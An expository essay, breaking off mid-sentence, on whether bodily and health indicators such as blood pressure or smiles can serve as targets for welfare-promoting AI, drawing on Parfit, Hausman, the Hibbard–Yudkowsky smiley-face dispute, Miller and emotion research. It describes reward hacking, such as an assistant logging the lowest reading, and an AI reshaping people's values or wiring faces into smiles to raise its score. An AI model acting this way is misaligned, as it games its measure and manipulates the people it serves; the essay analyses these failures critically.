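# Can bodily and health indicators serve as a target for AI systems that promote human welfare?

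## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Bodily and health indicators measure how a body is working or how healthy a person or population is. Examples include blood pressure, blood sugar and scores on a disability scale. An AI system meant to make people better off needs a target, and these indicators are attractive because they are easy to record and compare between people. Whether they are suitable depends on how closely they track what makes a life go well, and on whether they still do so when a capable system works to improve the indicators.

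Suppose an AI assistant manages a retired teacher's blood pressure. Two drugs have brought her systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, down from 155 to 135. A third drug brings it to 120 and lowers her risk of a stroke a little further, but it also leaves her tired by lunchtime and dizzy when she stands up, and she has given up her daily afternoon walk. Whether the assistant should keep her on the third drug depends on its aim. It should if it aims for a low reading, but not if it aims for her to feel well this month. If it aims to do what she would want, it has to find out how she weighs a slightly lower risk of stroke against her walk, and she may not know that herself.

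ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is funding assistants of roughly this kind. Its *ADVOCATE* programme, announced on 13 January 2026, supports the development of AI agents that would autonomously adjust heart patients' medications, diet and exercise. The American Hospital Association (2026) lists writing and modifying prescriptions among the planned tasks. There is still little evidence from ordinary care. In *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with few prospective tests in routine practice.

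### Readings, outcomes and scores

A bodily indicator is any measurement of the body's state, such as heart rate, blood sugar, a hormone level or a facial expression. A biomarker is a bodily indicator that medicine uses as a sign of disease, risk or response to treatment. In the standard American glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a biomarker by definition does not measure "how an individual feels, functions, or survives", which is a clinical outcome. In the teacher's case, the blood pressure reading is a biomarker, while the possible stroke and the current dizziness are clinical outcomes.

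Clinical outcomes can be recorded in several ways. A clinician can report a stroke, a stopwatch can time a walk, and a relative can keep a log of seizures. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group explains that a symptom known only to the patient, such as dizziness, can be recorded only through a patient-reported outcome, meaning the patient's own answer, which no clinician has amended or interpreted. An assistant connected only to a blood pressure cuff therefore has no data on dizziness, one of the two things at stake.

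A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that stands in for a clinical outcome when researchers test a treatment. Systolic pressure is the textbook example. A trial that counts strokes needs many patients and a long time, but trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure reduces strokes. The FDA, the American drug regulator, therefore accepts blood pressure readings in place of stroke counts, as it explains in *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. The FDA also warns that even a well-tested surrogate can mislead about a treatment's overall balance of benefit and harm, usually because the treatment has other effects that the surrogate does not measure, such as the teacher's dizziness.

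Health needs a definition narrow enough to leave open whether it tracks wellbeing. The World Health Organization defines health as a state of complete physical, mental and social wellbeing (quoted in *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024), which makes the two the same by definition. *Health, Disability, and Well-Being* (Schroeder, 2015) instead uses the ordinary medical sense, in which health is proper functioning. Healthy ears, for example, are ears that work as ears should. This definition does not imply that a deaf person's life goes worse in any respect, so whether it does can still be investigated.

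A health metric is a score that sums up the health of a person or a population. *Well-Being Adjusted Health Expectancy* (Muszyńska-Spielauer and Luy, 2022) describes the population version as a single number that combines information on health and mortality. Many such scores use QALYs or DALYs, which count years of life with an adjustment for illness. Subjective wellbeing is people's own account of how they are doing. Researchers ask people to evaluate their life or to report what they have been feeling. *Health and happiness*, a study of household surveys in Finland, Poland and Spain, also draws this distinction. The two answers can differ, so the teacher could rate her life eight out of ten and still report feeling miserable that afternoon.

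### Observing an indicator and optimising it

Van der Maden and colleagues write that wellbeing is not a naturally observable quantity. Anyone who wants a machine to raise it therefore has to pick a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. A proxy becomes a target when a person, an institution or an AI tries to improve it rather than just observe it. For an AI that learns by trial and error, the target is a reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour in training and so defines what it learns to pursue. The assistant's reward function might give one point for every reading below 130.

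A doctor uses blood pressure as evidence. If a patient's reading is high, the doctor asks whether she has missed a tablet, is in pain or has failing kidneys. The evidence is good as long as readings and health move together in ordinary patients. An AI assistant optimising for lower readings searches for anything that lowers them, whether or not it treats the patient. It could add a drug, tell her to sit quietly for half an hour before she puts on the cuff, or log the lowest of three readings. Any of these could improve its score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a proxy while doing worse on what the proxy stood for.

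The patient's blood pressure can also keep improving while she gets worse, even if nobody manipulates the reading. If *B*(*d*) is the good that a dose *d* does her by making a stroke less likely, and *C*(*d*) is the harm it does her through tiredness and dizziness, her net gain is *B*(*d*) − *C*(*d*). At low doses *B* rises quickly and *C* hardly at all, so in a clinic's records patients with lower pressure tend to be doing better. The net gain peaks at the dose where a little more of the drug would add as much to *C* as to *B*, but pressure keeps falling beyond that dose. An assistant that maximises the fall in pressure will therefore go past the best dose. The clinic's records may not reveal the problem, because the doctors who produced them stopped raising doses when patients complained.

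Doctors also act on readings, and some try to improve the numbers for their own sake. But a doctor who hears that the patient is dizzy can decide that the reading is no longer a good guide, whereas a system whose reward function contains only the reading has no reason to do so.

### What makes a life go well

If the reading is the wrong target, the right one depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it, which philosophers call welfare or wellbeing. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), introduced the usual classification of theories of welfare into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories.

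On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one, and health matters only as a cause of welfare. A stroke is bad because of the misery it brings and the pleasant years it takes away. High blood pressure, which usually has no symptoms, is bad only because it can lead to a stroke, whereas dizziness is bad while it is felt. Although feelings happen in bodies, Parfit denies that pleasures share any distinctive quality for a bodily sensor to detect. In his view, quenching a thirst and solving an intellectual problem feel nothing alike, and what they have in common is that the person wants the experience while having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being "confusedly euphoric". On the version of hedonism that looks to such preferences, he was better off without the drugs. Parfit also mentions people who take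 certain drugs and report that a sensation is the same as before but that they no longer dislike it. If the badness of pain lies in the dislike, a device that tracked only the sensation would record no improvement.

According to desire-fulfilment theories, what is best for people is what best fulfils their desires. Health is one of the things they want, and its importance varies from person to person. The teacher may care more about her walks than about a slightly smaller risk, and her neighbour may have the opposite preference. Parfit rejects the version that counts every desire because it implies that if you once wished a sick stranger well, your life improves when the stranger recovers, even if you never hear of it. A narrower version, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life, but some of these concern facts that never affect one's experience. Someone who strongly wants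 not to be deceived is worse off if they are deceived, even if they never find out, and neither a heart monitor nor a questionnaire could detect the loss.

Adding up fulfilled desires by their strength creates a different problem. Parfit imagines an injection, neither pleasant nor painful, that creates an intense desire every morning for another injection, with supplies guaranteed for life. The injections would greatly increase the total of fulfilled desires, yet hardly anyone would accept them. Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or a part of it, considered as a whole. Without such a restriction, an AI system that scored satisfied desires could raise its score by creating cravings that are easy to satisfy.

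Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. A case that Parfit takes from John Rawls shows their appeal. A man who could do important mathematics prefers, with full knowledge, to spend his life counting blades of grass. The Success Theory implies that this could be the better life for him, and many people cannot believe it. On objective list theories, health is part of welfare itself if it is on the list. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of beauty, but not health. Other philosophers do include health (Schroeder cites Kraut, Murphy and Finnis), and some think it is a serious objection to desire theories that they give health no value of its own. In AI research, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, list physical and mental health alongside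 life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and warn against AI that treats wellbeing as a single objective to maximise.

Parfit closes with a view that combines elements of these theories, on which what is good for someone is to have things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. Either half without the other is worth little or nothing. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) discusses a less prominent rival, the view that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life. If that view is right, life-satisfaction surveys could measure welfare directly. On the other theories, they are at best evidence of it. A blood pressure reading is not part of welfare on any of these theories.

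### Why health is not the same as wellbeing

Even a perfect measure of health might not measure welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes this argument in *Valuing Health*, in a passage on blindness that the health economics blog Econsalut (2017) reproduces. Suppose an analyst scores health states by their average effect on wellbeing, and suppose that blind people adapt. The analyst must then claim either that blind people have worse lives or that blindness is not a serious disability, and both claims are false. Hausman avoids this choice by not treating the seriousness of a health problem as an amount of lost wellbeing.

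Hausman (2012) argues in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* that blindness is serious because health matters for people's opportunities and their ability to run their own lives, as well as for how well off they are. Paraplegia rules out the same activities even for someone who has built an excellent life without them. Hausman adds the case of a young man too ill to join the army and help resist an invasion. He may be better off for his illness, though it keeps him from something to which he is deeply committed. This example is weaker than it looks, because a Success Theorist would reply that the man has a strong desire about his own life and that its frustration makes his life worse. The argument from paraplegia avoids this dispute with desire theories because it assumes only that people adapt.

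Hausman was answering John Broome, who holds that the burden of a disease is the whole loss of wellbeing that it causes. Disease deprives people of work, and with it income, companionship and self-esteem, so Broome sees no reason to count only the part that is ill health. He also doubts that anyone can isolate that part, because asthma is less bad in good housing and blindness is less bad with internet access. Hausman replies that forecasting a disease's effect on wellbeing would require forecasting economic growth, technology, schooling and political stability, which no health department can do. A department can count malaria deaths by age, and that figure is useful before anyone translates it into wellbeing.

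The reply works for health departments, which have a limited job, but it is less helpful for an AI whose stated purpose is human welfare. If Hausman is right that health and wellbeing differ, such an AI could infer wellbeing from health data, which is how Hausman thinks policy should use the data, but more health would not count as success in itself. Hausman also doubts that anyone can measure wellbeing as science and policy require. Anna Alexandrova objects in *Is Well-being Measurable after All?* that this doubt depends on a demanding conception of wellbeing and too pessimistic a view of existing measures. If Alexandrova is right, the case for falling back on health indicators is weaker.

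Valuing a health state also requires choosing whose activities to judge it by. In *Valuing health*, an article separate from the book, Hausman contrasts a private evaluation, relative to the goals and activities a person has already chosen, with a public one, relative to the whole range of important goals and activities. Dizziness on standing may hardly trouble someone who spends the day reading, but it ends a roofer's career. An assistant serving one patient can ask about her goals and activities. An institution that allocates treatment to millions has reason to consider the range of lives a condition rules out, and Hausman argues that it should.

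How closely wellbeing follows health depends on what an illness does. Schroeder separates the pain and distress that ill health causes from the limits it puts on what people can do. Pain and distress generally lower welfare on nearly any theory. The effect of losing an ability depends on what replaces it. A shellfish allergy doesn't make a committed vegetarian worse off, and wheelchair basketball can be as absorbing as football, but a clarinettist whose arthritis ends an orchestral career may find no substitute. The teacher's tiredness therefore counts against the third drug on almost any view of welfare, while her lost walk counts against it to the extent that what she does instead is less good.

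### The links between a reading and a good life

An argument for using bodily and health indicators as a target for AI must rely on some or all of the following inferences, each of which can fail even if the others hold.

1. From signal to feeling: whether a heart rate, a hormone level or a smile shows what the person feels.
2. From biomarker to clinical outcome: whether a treatment that improves the reading also makes people live longer, function better or feel better.
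3. From health to a score: whether one number can rank states as different as deafness and paraplegia. Hausman argues that there is no fact about which of two such states contains more health, so a score has to express a judgement of how good each state is.
4. From health to reported wellbeing: whether healthier people report better lives, and whether a change in someone's health changes the report.
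5. From health and reported wellbeing to choice: whether people who understand the options choose what would make them healthier, or what would raise their own ratings of their lives.

Designs differ in which of these they need. An AI that rewards itself for smiling faces depends almost entirely on the inference from signal to feeling and could ignore strokes. The teacher's assistant doesn't need that inference if it asks her how she feels, but it still needs the inference from blood pressure to stroke and a way to weigh the stroke against the walk.

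## Proposals to aim AI at the body or at visible happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, made an early proposal to aim AI at visible happiness. He wanted to protect people from machines much more intelligent than they are. He did not trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might search them for loopholes. A machine that learns needs something to reinforce its behaviour, and Hibbard suggested using human happiness.

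Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that people's happiness reinforces the machines' behaviour and their unhappiness discourages it. The complex machines would also learn to predict happiness, and these predictions would count as values too. Without them, a machine would respond only to people's current expressions and would never choose something unpleasant that benefits them later, such as a visit to the dentist.

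Hibbard thought machines could learn to predict health and wealth in the same way and value those. But he warned against reducing their values to a single number such as average happiness. If one person scores 8 and another scores 2, the average is 5, and if the second person dies, it rises to 8. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

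The complex machine in this design acts to raise the recogniser's score, which is a proxy for happiness. Training has matched the score to happiness only on the examples the engineers labelled.

### The dispute over tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued that a machine's score for producing happy faces and voices would stop reflecting people's happiness. The machine could give everyone a euphoric drug, he wrote, or build enormous numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. It would seem to work well until it had the power to do such things. His objection appears in a May 2003 email exchange preserved in Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003).

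Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family life, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's attachment to warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He added that he liked to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

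Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a tiny smiley-face would not fool it. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they made the AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a person.

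In response, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. A machine can tell two pictures apart by detecting that their pixels differ, but classifying them as smiles or non-smiles requires a boundary that the pictures don't contain. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. These examples fit a rule that counts only smiles on living human faces, but they also fit a rule that counts anything with the right curves, including a molecular smiley-face. Both rules fit because no molecular smiley-face is among the examples.

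Adding examples is of limited help. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) considers black-and-white images of 256 × 256 (65,536) pixels. There are *N* = 2^65,536 possible images and 2^*N* ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining ways, so *k* labels still leave 2^(*N* − *k*). The one a machine settles on depends on the kinds of rule its learning algorithm favours. Training also cannot cover the cases that matter most. As Yudkowsky pointed out in an earlier message, a weak AI can't make molecular smiley-faces, so its trainers never get to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, its trainers' frowns are too few to outweigh the smiley-faces.

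Hibbard had already revised the design in a 2004 paper, replacing the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning and is reinforced when people agree with its judgements. In his last message in the 2006 exchange, he argued that people agree almost unanimously on what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. Yudkowsky thought the same problem remained, because the machine would now need to distinguish real agreement from tiny loudspeakers that broadcast approval.

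Hibbard's optimism about recognition has held up well. A current language model, asked whether a microscopic smiley-face is a happy person, will say no. Yudkowsky's count of possible rules doesn't show that a learner will choose a bad one, because the same count applies to recognising cats, which machines do reliably. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses the related question of whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think it easier to give AI human values, given that GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well.

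However, the complex machine in the 2001 design gets its values from a simpler recogniser that is fixed in advance, not from its own understanding. It could distinguish a smiley-face from a person and still produce smiley-faces because the recogniser gives them a high score. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this with contraception. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that they should avoid contraceptives.

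Yudkowsky also has an objection that applies even if the recogniser is perfect and accepts only real human smiles. A sufficiently powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles, which would be real but would not come from feeling happy. This is the more damaging objection for anyone who wants to use a bodily indicator as a target, because a better sensor would not solve the problem.

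Soares explains why rewriting the goal is unlikely to help. In nearly all human experience, things that look happy and human have been about two metres tall and have mattered morally, so nobody needed to specify their size or moral worth. If a goal specifies only the number of such things, the machine can choose their size and worth, and small objects with no moral worth are the easiest to make in bulk. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can drug them. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Each ban rules out one method, but the machine still maximizes the count.

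Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, raised the point about pleasure centres with Hibbard in 2006. Hibbard replied that most people would not regard someone in that condition as having "long-term life satisfaction", which he now wanted the machine to promote. People recognise it in others who are active and loved and who do meaningful work. Life satisfaction is a better target than a smile, but it loses much of the original proposal's simplicity, because a camera can record an expression in a moment, whereas judging whether a life is satisfying requires knowledge of the whole life.

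### Changing people to suit the target

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard acknowledged that his own idea had a fault, because the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but now called it moot. Soares's paper cites Hibbard's work of that year as acknowledging that the machine would build simple imitations of happy people, but the error Hibbard admitted concerns real people who are genuinely satisfied.

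Suppose the retired teacher from the blood pressure example rates her life at 0.8 with her daily walk and 0.5 without it. An assistant that aims for a high rating could find her a treatment that lets her walk. It could also persuade her, over several months, that walks are overrated, until she rates a life without them at 0.8. In the second case, every sensor still works and her rating is honest.

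Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* offers a remedy. Let *V*(*t*, *L*) be the value a person would place on a life *L*, judged by the values she holds at time *t*. The faulty design maximises *V*(later, *L*), which the machine can raise by improving her life or by changing her values. Hibbard's replacement maximises *V*(now, *L*). Judged by the teacher's present values, the life without walks scores 0.5, even if she would later be content with it, so the assistant gains nothing by persuading her to stop valuing walks. The design also counts only people who are alive when the machine starts work, so that it can't raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please.

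To estimate these values, a first system observes people and builds a model of each person, without acting on the world. A second system shows a modelled person a simulation of a possible future and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. Hibbard admits that the modelled person only looks at this future and does not live in it. This matters for health because someone who has never been blind may rate life with blindness much lower than blind people do. Holding present values fixed protects people from manipulation, but ignores what they might learn from experience. Hibbard suggests updating the values periodically as people change, but concedes that this has its own risks.

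The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned against using AI to engineer human preferences. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, agreed with the warning and left open how people today would value futures in which their values had changed. This later work keeps little of the 2001 proposal. It replaces visible expressions of happiness with people's own evaluations of possible lives as the machine's target.

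### Goals that the brain does not know about

Bodily needs might seem safer from this kind of manipulation. An AI could persuade the teacher to care less about walking, but persuasion would not reduce the amount of blood her kidneys need. In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that AI researchers pay too much attention to what people say and choose, and too little to what he calls embodied values.

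Miller begins with homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities within certain ranges without conscious control. People had immune systems long before they learned, through medical research, how they work. Pregnancy and the body's defences against cancer also involve processes that nobody can feel or describe. Miller treats this regulation as a kind of revealed preference. Just as economists infer what people want from what they buy, biologists can infer what the body is organised to achieve from how it responds to change.

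An AI that relies on conversation would miss these goals because it can't question organs such as the liver. Miller therefore wants AI systems to learn from evolutionary biology and medicine, and to receive data from sensors on, in or around the body. He leaves open whether the AI systems should also control drugs or hormones directly.

In some of Miller's examples, AI uses knowledge of the body only to serve a person's own purposes. A self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash could use the last moments before impact to influence which injuries its passengers suffer. Miller, a professor, would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands, but he thinks a dancer might give more weight to knees and ankles. The car would need detailed knowledge of anatomy, and it would also need to know what each passenger does with their body, which it could not learn from anatomy.

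In Miller's harder cases, the body and the mind conflict. A girl with anorexia believes that she is overweight and should not eat today, while her slow heartbeat and low blood pressure indicate that she may soon die. A student who has failed his classes and lost his girlfriend wants to kill himself, but his organs keep working to keep him alive. Miller suggests that in both cases we might want an AI to give weight to the body's goals. It could urge the student to call his mother or find professional help.

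Miller also describes cases in which the mind should perhaps take priority over the body. Someone with a terminal disease and severe chronic pain may want to die although their body is still fighting the disease. Miller thinks we might want medical AI to honour an advance directive, a document written earlier that states the person's wishes about treatment. Firefighters and volunteers in dangerous medical trials risk their bodies for other people. Miller asks whether an AI should side with them, and whether it should also let a religious believer carry out a suicide bombing.

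Bodily readings cannot settle these cases. The student and the dying patient both have bodies that are working to survive, so a system that used only bodily readings would have to treat their wishes alike. The girl's refusal to eat rests on a false belief, and the student's despair may pass with the crisis that caused it. The patient, however, may understand the illness correctly and have held the same view for years, as many people who refuse life-prolonging treatment have. The firefighter and the bomber differ in what they do to other people, and an AI would ignore that difference if it stopped both to protect their bodies or helped both to carry out their wishes.

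### What bodily targets have in their favour

The best argument for bodily targets is that some people cannot say what they want. Miller lists people who are asleep, in a coma or under general anaesthetic, as well as infants and people with dementia. Methods that learn human values from speech or choices get little data from these people. An anaesthetist can't ask a patient how she is doing during an operation, but can see that her oxygen level is falling and act at once, and an AI in the same position would be right to do the same.

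Readings can also correct mistaken wishes, or at least reveal them. The girl with anorexia doesn't know how close she is to heart failure. A person with an undetected tumour has no wish about it, but would have a strong one if they knew. On a desire-fulfilment theory, this is a reason to measure the body, because it helps identify what the person would want if better informed.

A third advantage of bodily indicators is that they don't rely on self-report. People play down symptoms and forget how they felt last month, and Hibbard's admitted error shows that an AI could influence what they say by changing what they expect. A blood sugar reading doesn't depend on the patient's mood or candour, so it is a useful check on an AI that otherwise relies on people's answers. For example, if an assistant reports that its patient is increasingly content while she steadily loses weight, someone should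 investigate.

These are good reasons to collect bodily data, and for an unconscious patient the data may be nearly the only evidence available. But those reasons don't imply that keeping a reading in range is itself good for the patient. An anaesthetist keeps a patient's oxygen level up so that the patient can wake and resume their life.

### From regulation to welfare

An embodied value can be a target in its own right only if the fact that the body regulates something is a reason to think that it is good for the person. Miller supports the idea that bodies have goals by comparing them with a thermostat, which has the goal of keeping a house within a certain temperature range although it feels nothing. This comparison supports the claim about goals, but it weakens the claim that what the body regulates is good for the person, because a thermostat set to 35 degrees in a bedroom will maintain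 that temperature as reliably as any other without making anyone better off.

The body also sometimes defends the wrong setting. In people whose blood pressure has been high for years, the reflexes that steady it adjust to the higher level and resist a fall. When the teacher's pressure was 155, her body was to some extent defending that level. In an allergy, the immune system mounts a well-organised attack on harmless pollen. A doctor regards both as faults, and that judgement requires a standard other than whatever the body is regulating.

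Miller could reply that a bodily mechanism should be judged by what it evolved to do. The immune system evolved to fight infection, so an attack on pollen is a malfunction. This reply works for allergies, but evolved functions serve reproduction, and they promote survival and comfort only to the extent that these helped our ancestors leave descendants. Miller observes that, in evolutionary terms, the rest of the body exists to serve the ovaries and testes, and he suggests that AI might serve the interests of the genes they carry. Someone who uses contraception because she doesn't want children defeats one of the body's central functions. If evolved function determined welfare, contraception would make her worse off, and very few people would accept that.

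The body's defences and the person's interests also diverge with age. Miller says these defences work against death from cancer especially in youth. Evolutionary theory predicts this, because a death after the reproductive years has little effect on the number of descendants. The retired teacher still has good reason to avoid a tumour, and an AI that cared about her would try to protect her more than her body evolved to.

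The argument lacks a premise about welfare. A stable blood sugar level may be good for someone because she feels ill without it, or because it keeps her able to do what she cares about. Either would be a good reason, but it would come from a theory of what makes her life go well. The body's regulation is then evidence about how to improve her life, and the AI should disregard it where following it would not make her life go better.

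### Values grounded in affect

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, take a position between Miller's and Hibbard's. They ground values in affect, meaning how good or bad a creature feels and how aroused it is. Affect depends on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. On this view, the body matters because it contributes to feeling, so a quantity that the body regulates but that never influences feeling has no value of its own.

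Sennesh and Ramstead begin with a difficulty in learning values from behaviour. What people do depends on both their values and their beliefs, and many combinations of the two would produce the same action. If the teacher skips a tablet, she may dislike its side effects or think she has already taken it. Sennesh and Ramstead also regard self-report as a poor measure of preferences, so they want AI systems to model how feelings arise and the bodily facts behind them, which would narrow down the possible explanations.

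The name of the hypothesis comes from taxis, the movement of simple organisms towards or away from something. A worm looking for food can sense whether its concentration is rising or falling as it moves. If *c* is the concentration at the worm's position, the proposed signal is

*r*(*t*) = d/d*t* log *c*(*t*).

The signal is positive when the worm moves towards more food and negative when it moves away. Because of the logarithm, only relative change counts, so a rise from 1 to 2 produces the same total signal as a rise from 100 to 200. The worm's internal state determines the weight of each attractant. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that animals with brains later came to steer in a similar way through a space of bodily states, and that a signal of this type underlies feeling good or bad.

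If they are right, feeling good signals that an animal's situation is improving, rather than how good the situation is. A worm resting in plentiful food, for example, has *r* = 0. An AI that tried to keep such a signal high from moment to moment would place no value on a comfortable but unchanging life. Sennesh and Ramstead ask only that an aligned AI represent people's affective states. They do not propose keeping the signal high, and they leave open what the AI should do with the states it represents.

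A bodily measurement would still need interpretation. Sennesh and Ramstead note that people can experience a raised heart rate as romantic attraction or as the effect of exercise, depending on what they believe about their situation. The evidence they discuss comes mainly from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm they chose partly because it does not learn to connect events across time. They acknowledge that a model of human affect would have to include such learning, along with concepts and an understanding of other minds. Until someone builds that model, the hypothesis gives engineers no quantity they could measure in a person and use as a target for an AI.

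## How well bodily signals show what people feel

Watches, cameras and saliva tests record several bodily changes that accompany strong feelings. Most of these changes come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands unconsciously. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort, and its parasympathetic branch slows the heart and supports rest and digestion. An AI that uses such a signal has to infer the feeling from the bodily change, but many other things can cause the same change.

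### What the signals respond to

Heart rate rises when sympathetic activity increases or parasympathetic activity falls. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, usually falls under strain because the parasympathetic branch produces much of that variation. Skin conductance, which is how easily a tiny electric current passes across the skin, rises with sweating. Cortisol, a hormone from the adrenal glands, helps release stored energy. It peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event, but it also follows a daily rhythm, so a high morning reading may only reflect that someone has recently got up. Facial movement differs from the other signals because people can control much of it and use it to communicate.

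Bodily signals show arousal better than valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, because the body prepares for action in much the same way whether or not the action is welcome. Running from a dog and running to meet a friend both require more oxygen in the legs. If a woman's heart speeds up when the phone rings, she may be dreading a test result or hoping to hear from her daughter. Climbing the stairs would also speed it up, and a beta blocker, a common type of heart drug, would slow it whatever she felt.

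Some signals do carry information about valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, treats skin conductance and pupil size mainly as signs of arousal, but links heart rate, facial muscle activity and the startle reflex to valence. The evidence for these links comes largely from laboratory experiments, and the links can depend on the task. For example, people's hearts tend to slow when they look at unpleasant photographs but speed up in a real emergency.

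### The search for bodily fingerprints

A combination of bodily signals might identify a feeling even if no single signal can. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether each emotion has a bodily "fingerprint", a pattern of heart rate, breathing and sweating that occurs in that emotion and no other. The opposing view is that an angry person may shout, freeze, cry or laugh, depending on the situation, and that the body adjusts to support that reaction. The bodily patterns in anger would then vary widely and overlap with those in fear.

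Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies of 8,443 people. The experimenters had induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state, for instance with films or imagery, and recorded how the body responded. Across emotions, 59.4% of the bodily measures increased, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal within each emotion, and the method used to induce it explained little of this variation.

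Siegel and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify emotions from the whole pattern of signals. It detected anger fairly often but mistook other emotions for anger nearly as often, so its "anger" label was a poor guide to what people felt. However, the data were limited, because most experiments had recorded only a few signals and the team had to estimate more than half of the values.

This meta-analysis tested emotion categories and left pleasure and displeasure to a separate report. An AI that serves someone's welfare needs to know whether she feels bad more than whether she is angry or afraid. Bodily signals that don't distinguish anger from fear could still show that she feels bad, but the results give some indirect evidence against this, because happiness was among the emotions that the bodily patterns didn't clearly separate.

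### What a smile shows

Facial expressions seem more promising, since people routinely use them to judge what others feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry. An expression is reliable if it appears in most cases of an emotion, and specific if it rarely appears without that emotion. Inferring happiness from a smile requires both reliability and specificity.

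Facial expressions match emotions more often than chance would predict, but people usually don't make the expression commonly expected for what they feel. In the largest meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues discuss, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people, the expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of the emotion was 0.31, so one accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

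Most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion, so the specificity of expressions is largely unknown. Specificity strongly affects how often it is wrong to infer an emotion from an expression. Suppose someone is happy a fifth of the time and smiles in 35% of her happy moments and 15% of the others. Out of 100 moments, she smiles in 7 happy ones and 12 others, so a camera system that classifies every smile as happiness would be wrong about 12 of her 19 smiles.

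Researchers in two field studies looked for the Duchenne smile in judo fighters who had just won their matches. This smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many psychologists have regarded it as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

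In a 2017 test, software that identifies which facial muscles have moved agreed with expert coders less than 83% of the time on everyday images, compared with over 90% on posed, well-lit ones. Even if better cameras closed that gap, engineers might still not know why the muscles moved. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a commentary in which Jessica Tracy and other researchers argue that expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six basic emotions one to one. They propose studying faces together with the voice, the head and the rest of the body. That might help to distinguish an embarrassed smile from a delighted one.

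Any such system is also hard to check. Barrett and colleagues point out that no objective measure identifies an emotion, so researchers have to compare a face or a pulse with what participants report, what observers judge or what the researchers themselves assume a situation will evoke. They most often use self-report, so even if a sensor collects data without asking people anything, the evidence that it measures feelings usually comes from people's answers.

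### Three months with a watch

Laboratory experiments last minutes and evoke emotions on purpose. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, instead tested a consumer device in ordinary life. They used data from a project to develop an early warning system for depression, in which students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin VivoSmart 4 watch for 85 days and answered up to four short surveys a day on their phones. The analysis included 781 students, though fewer had enough data on stress and sleep.

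The surveys asked students to rate statements from 1 to 7. Siepe and colleagues compared each rating of stress or tiredness with the average of the watch's readings in the half hour around the survey. For student *i* at time *t*, their model was, in outline,

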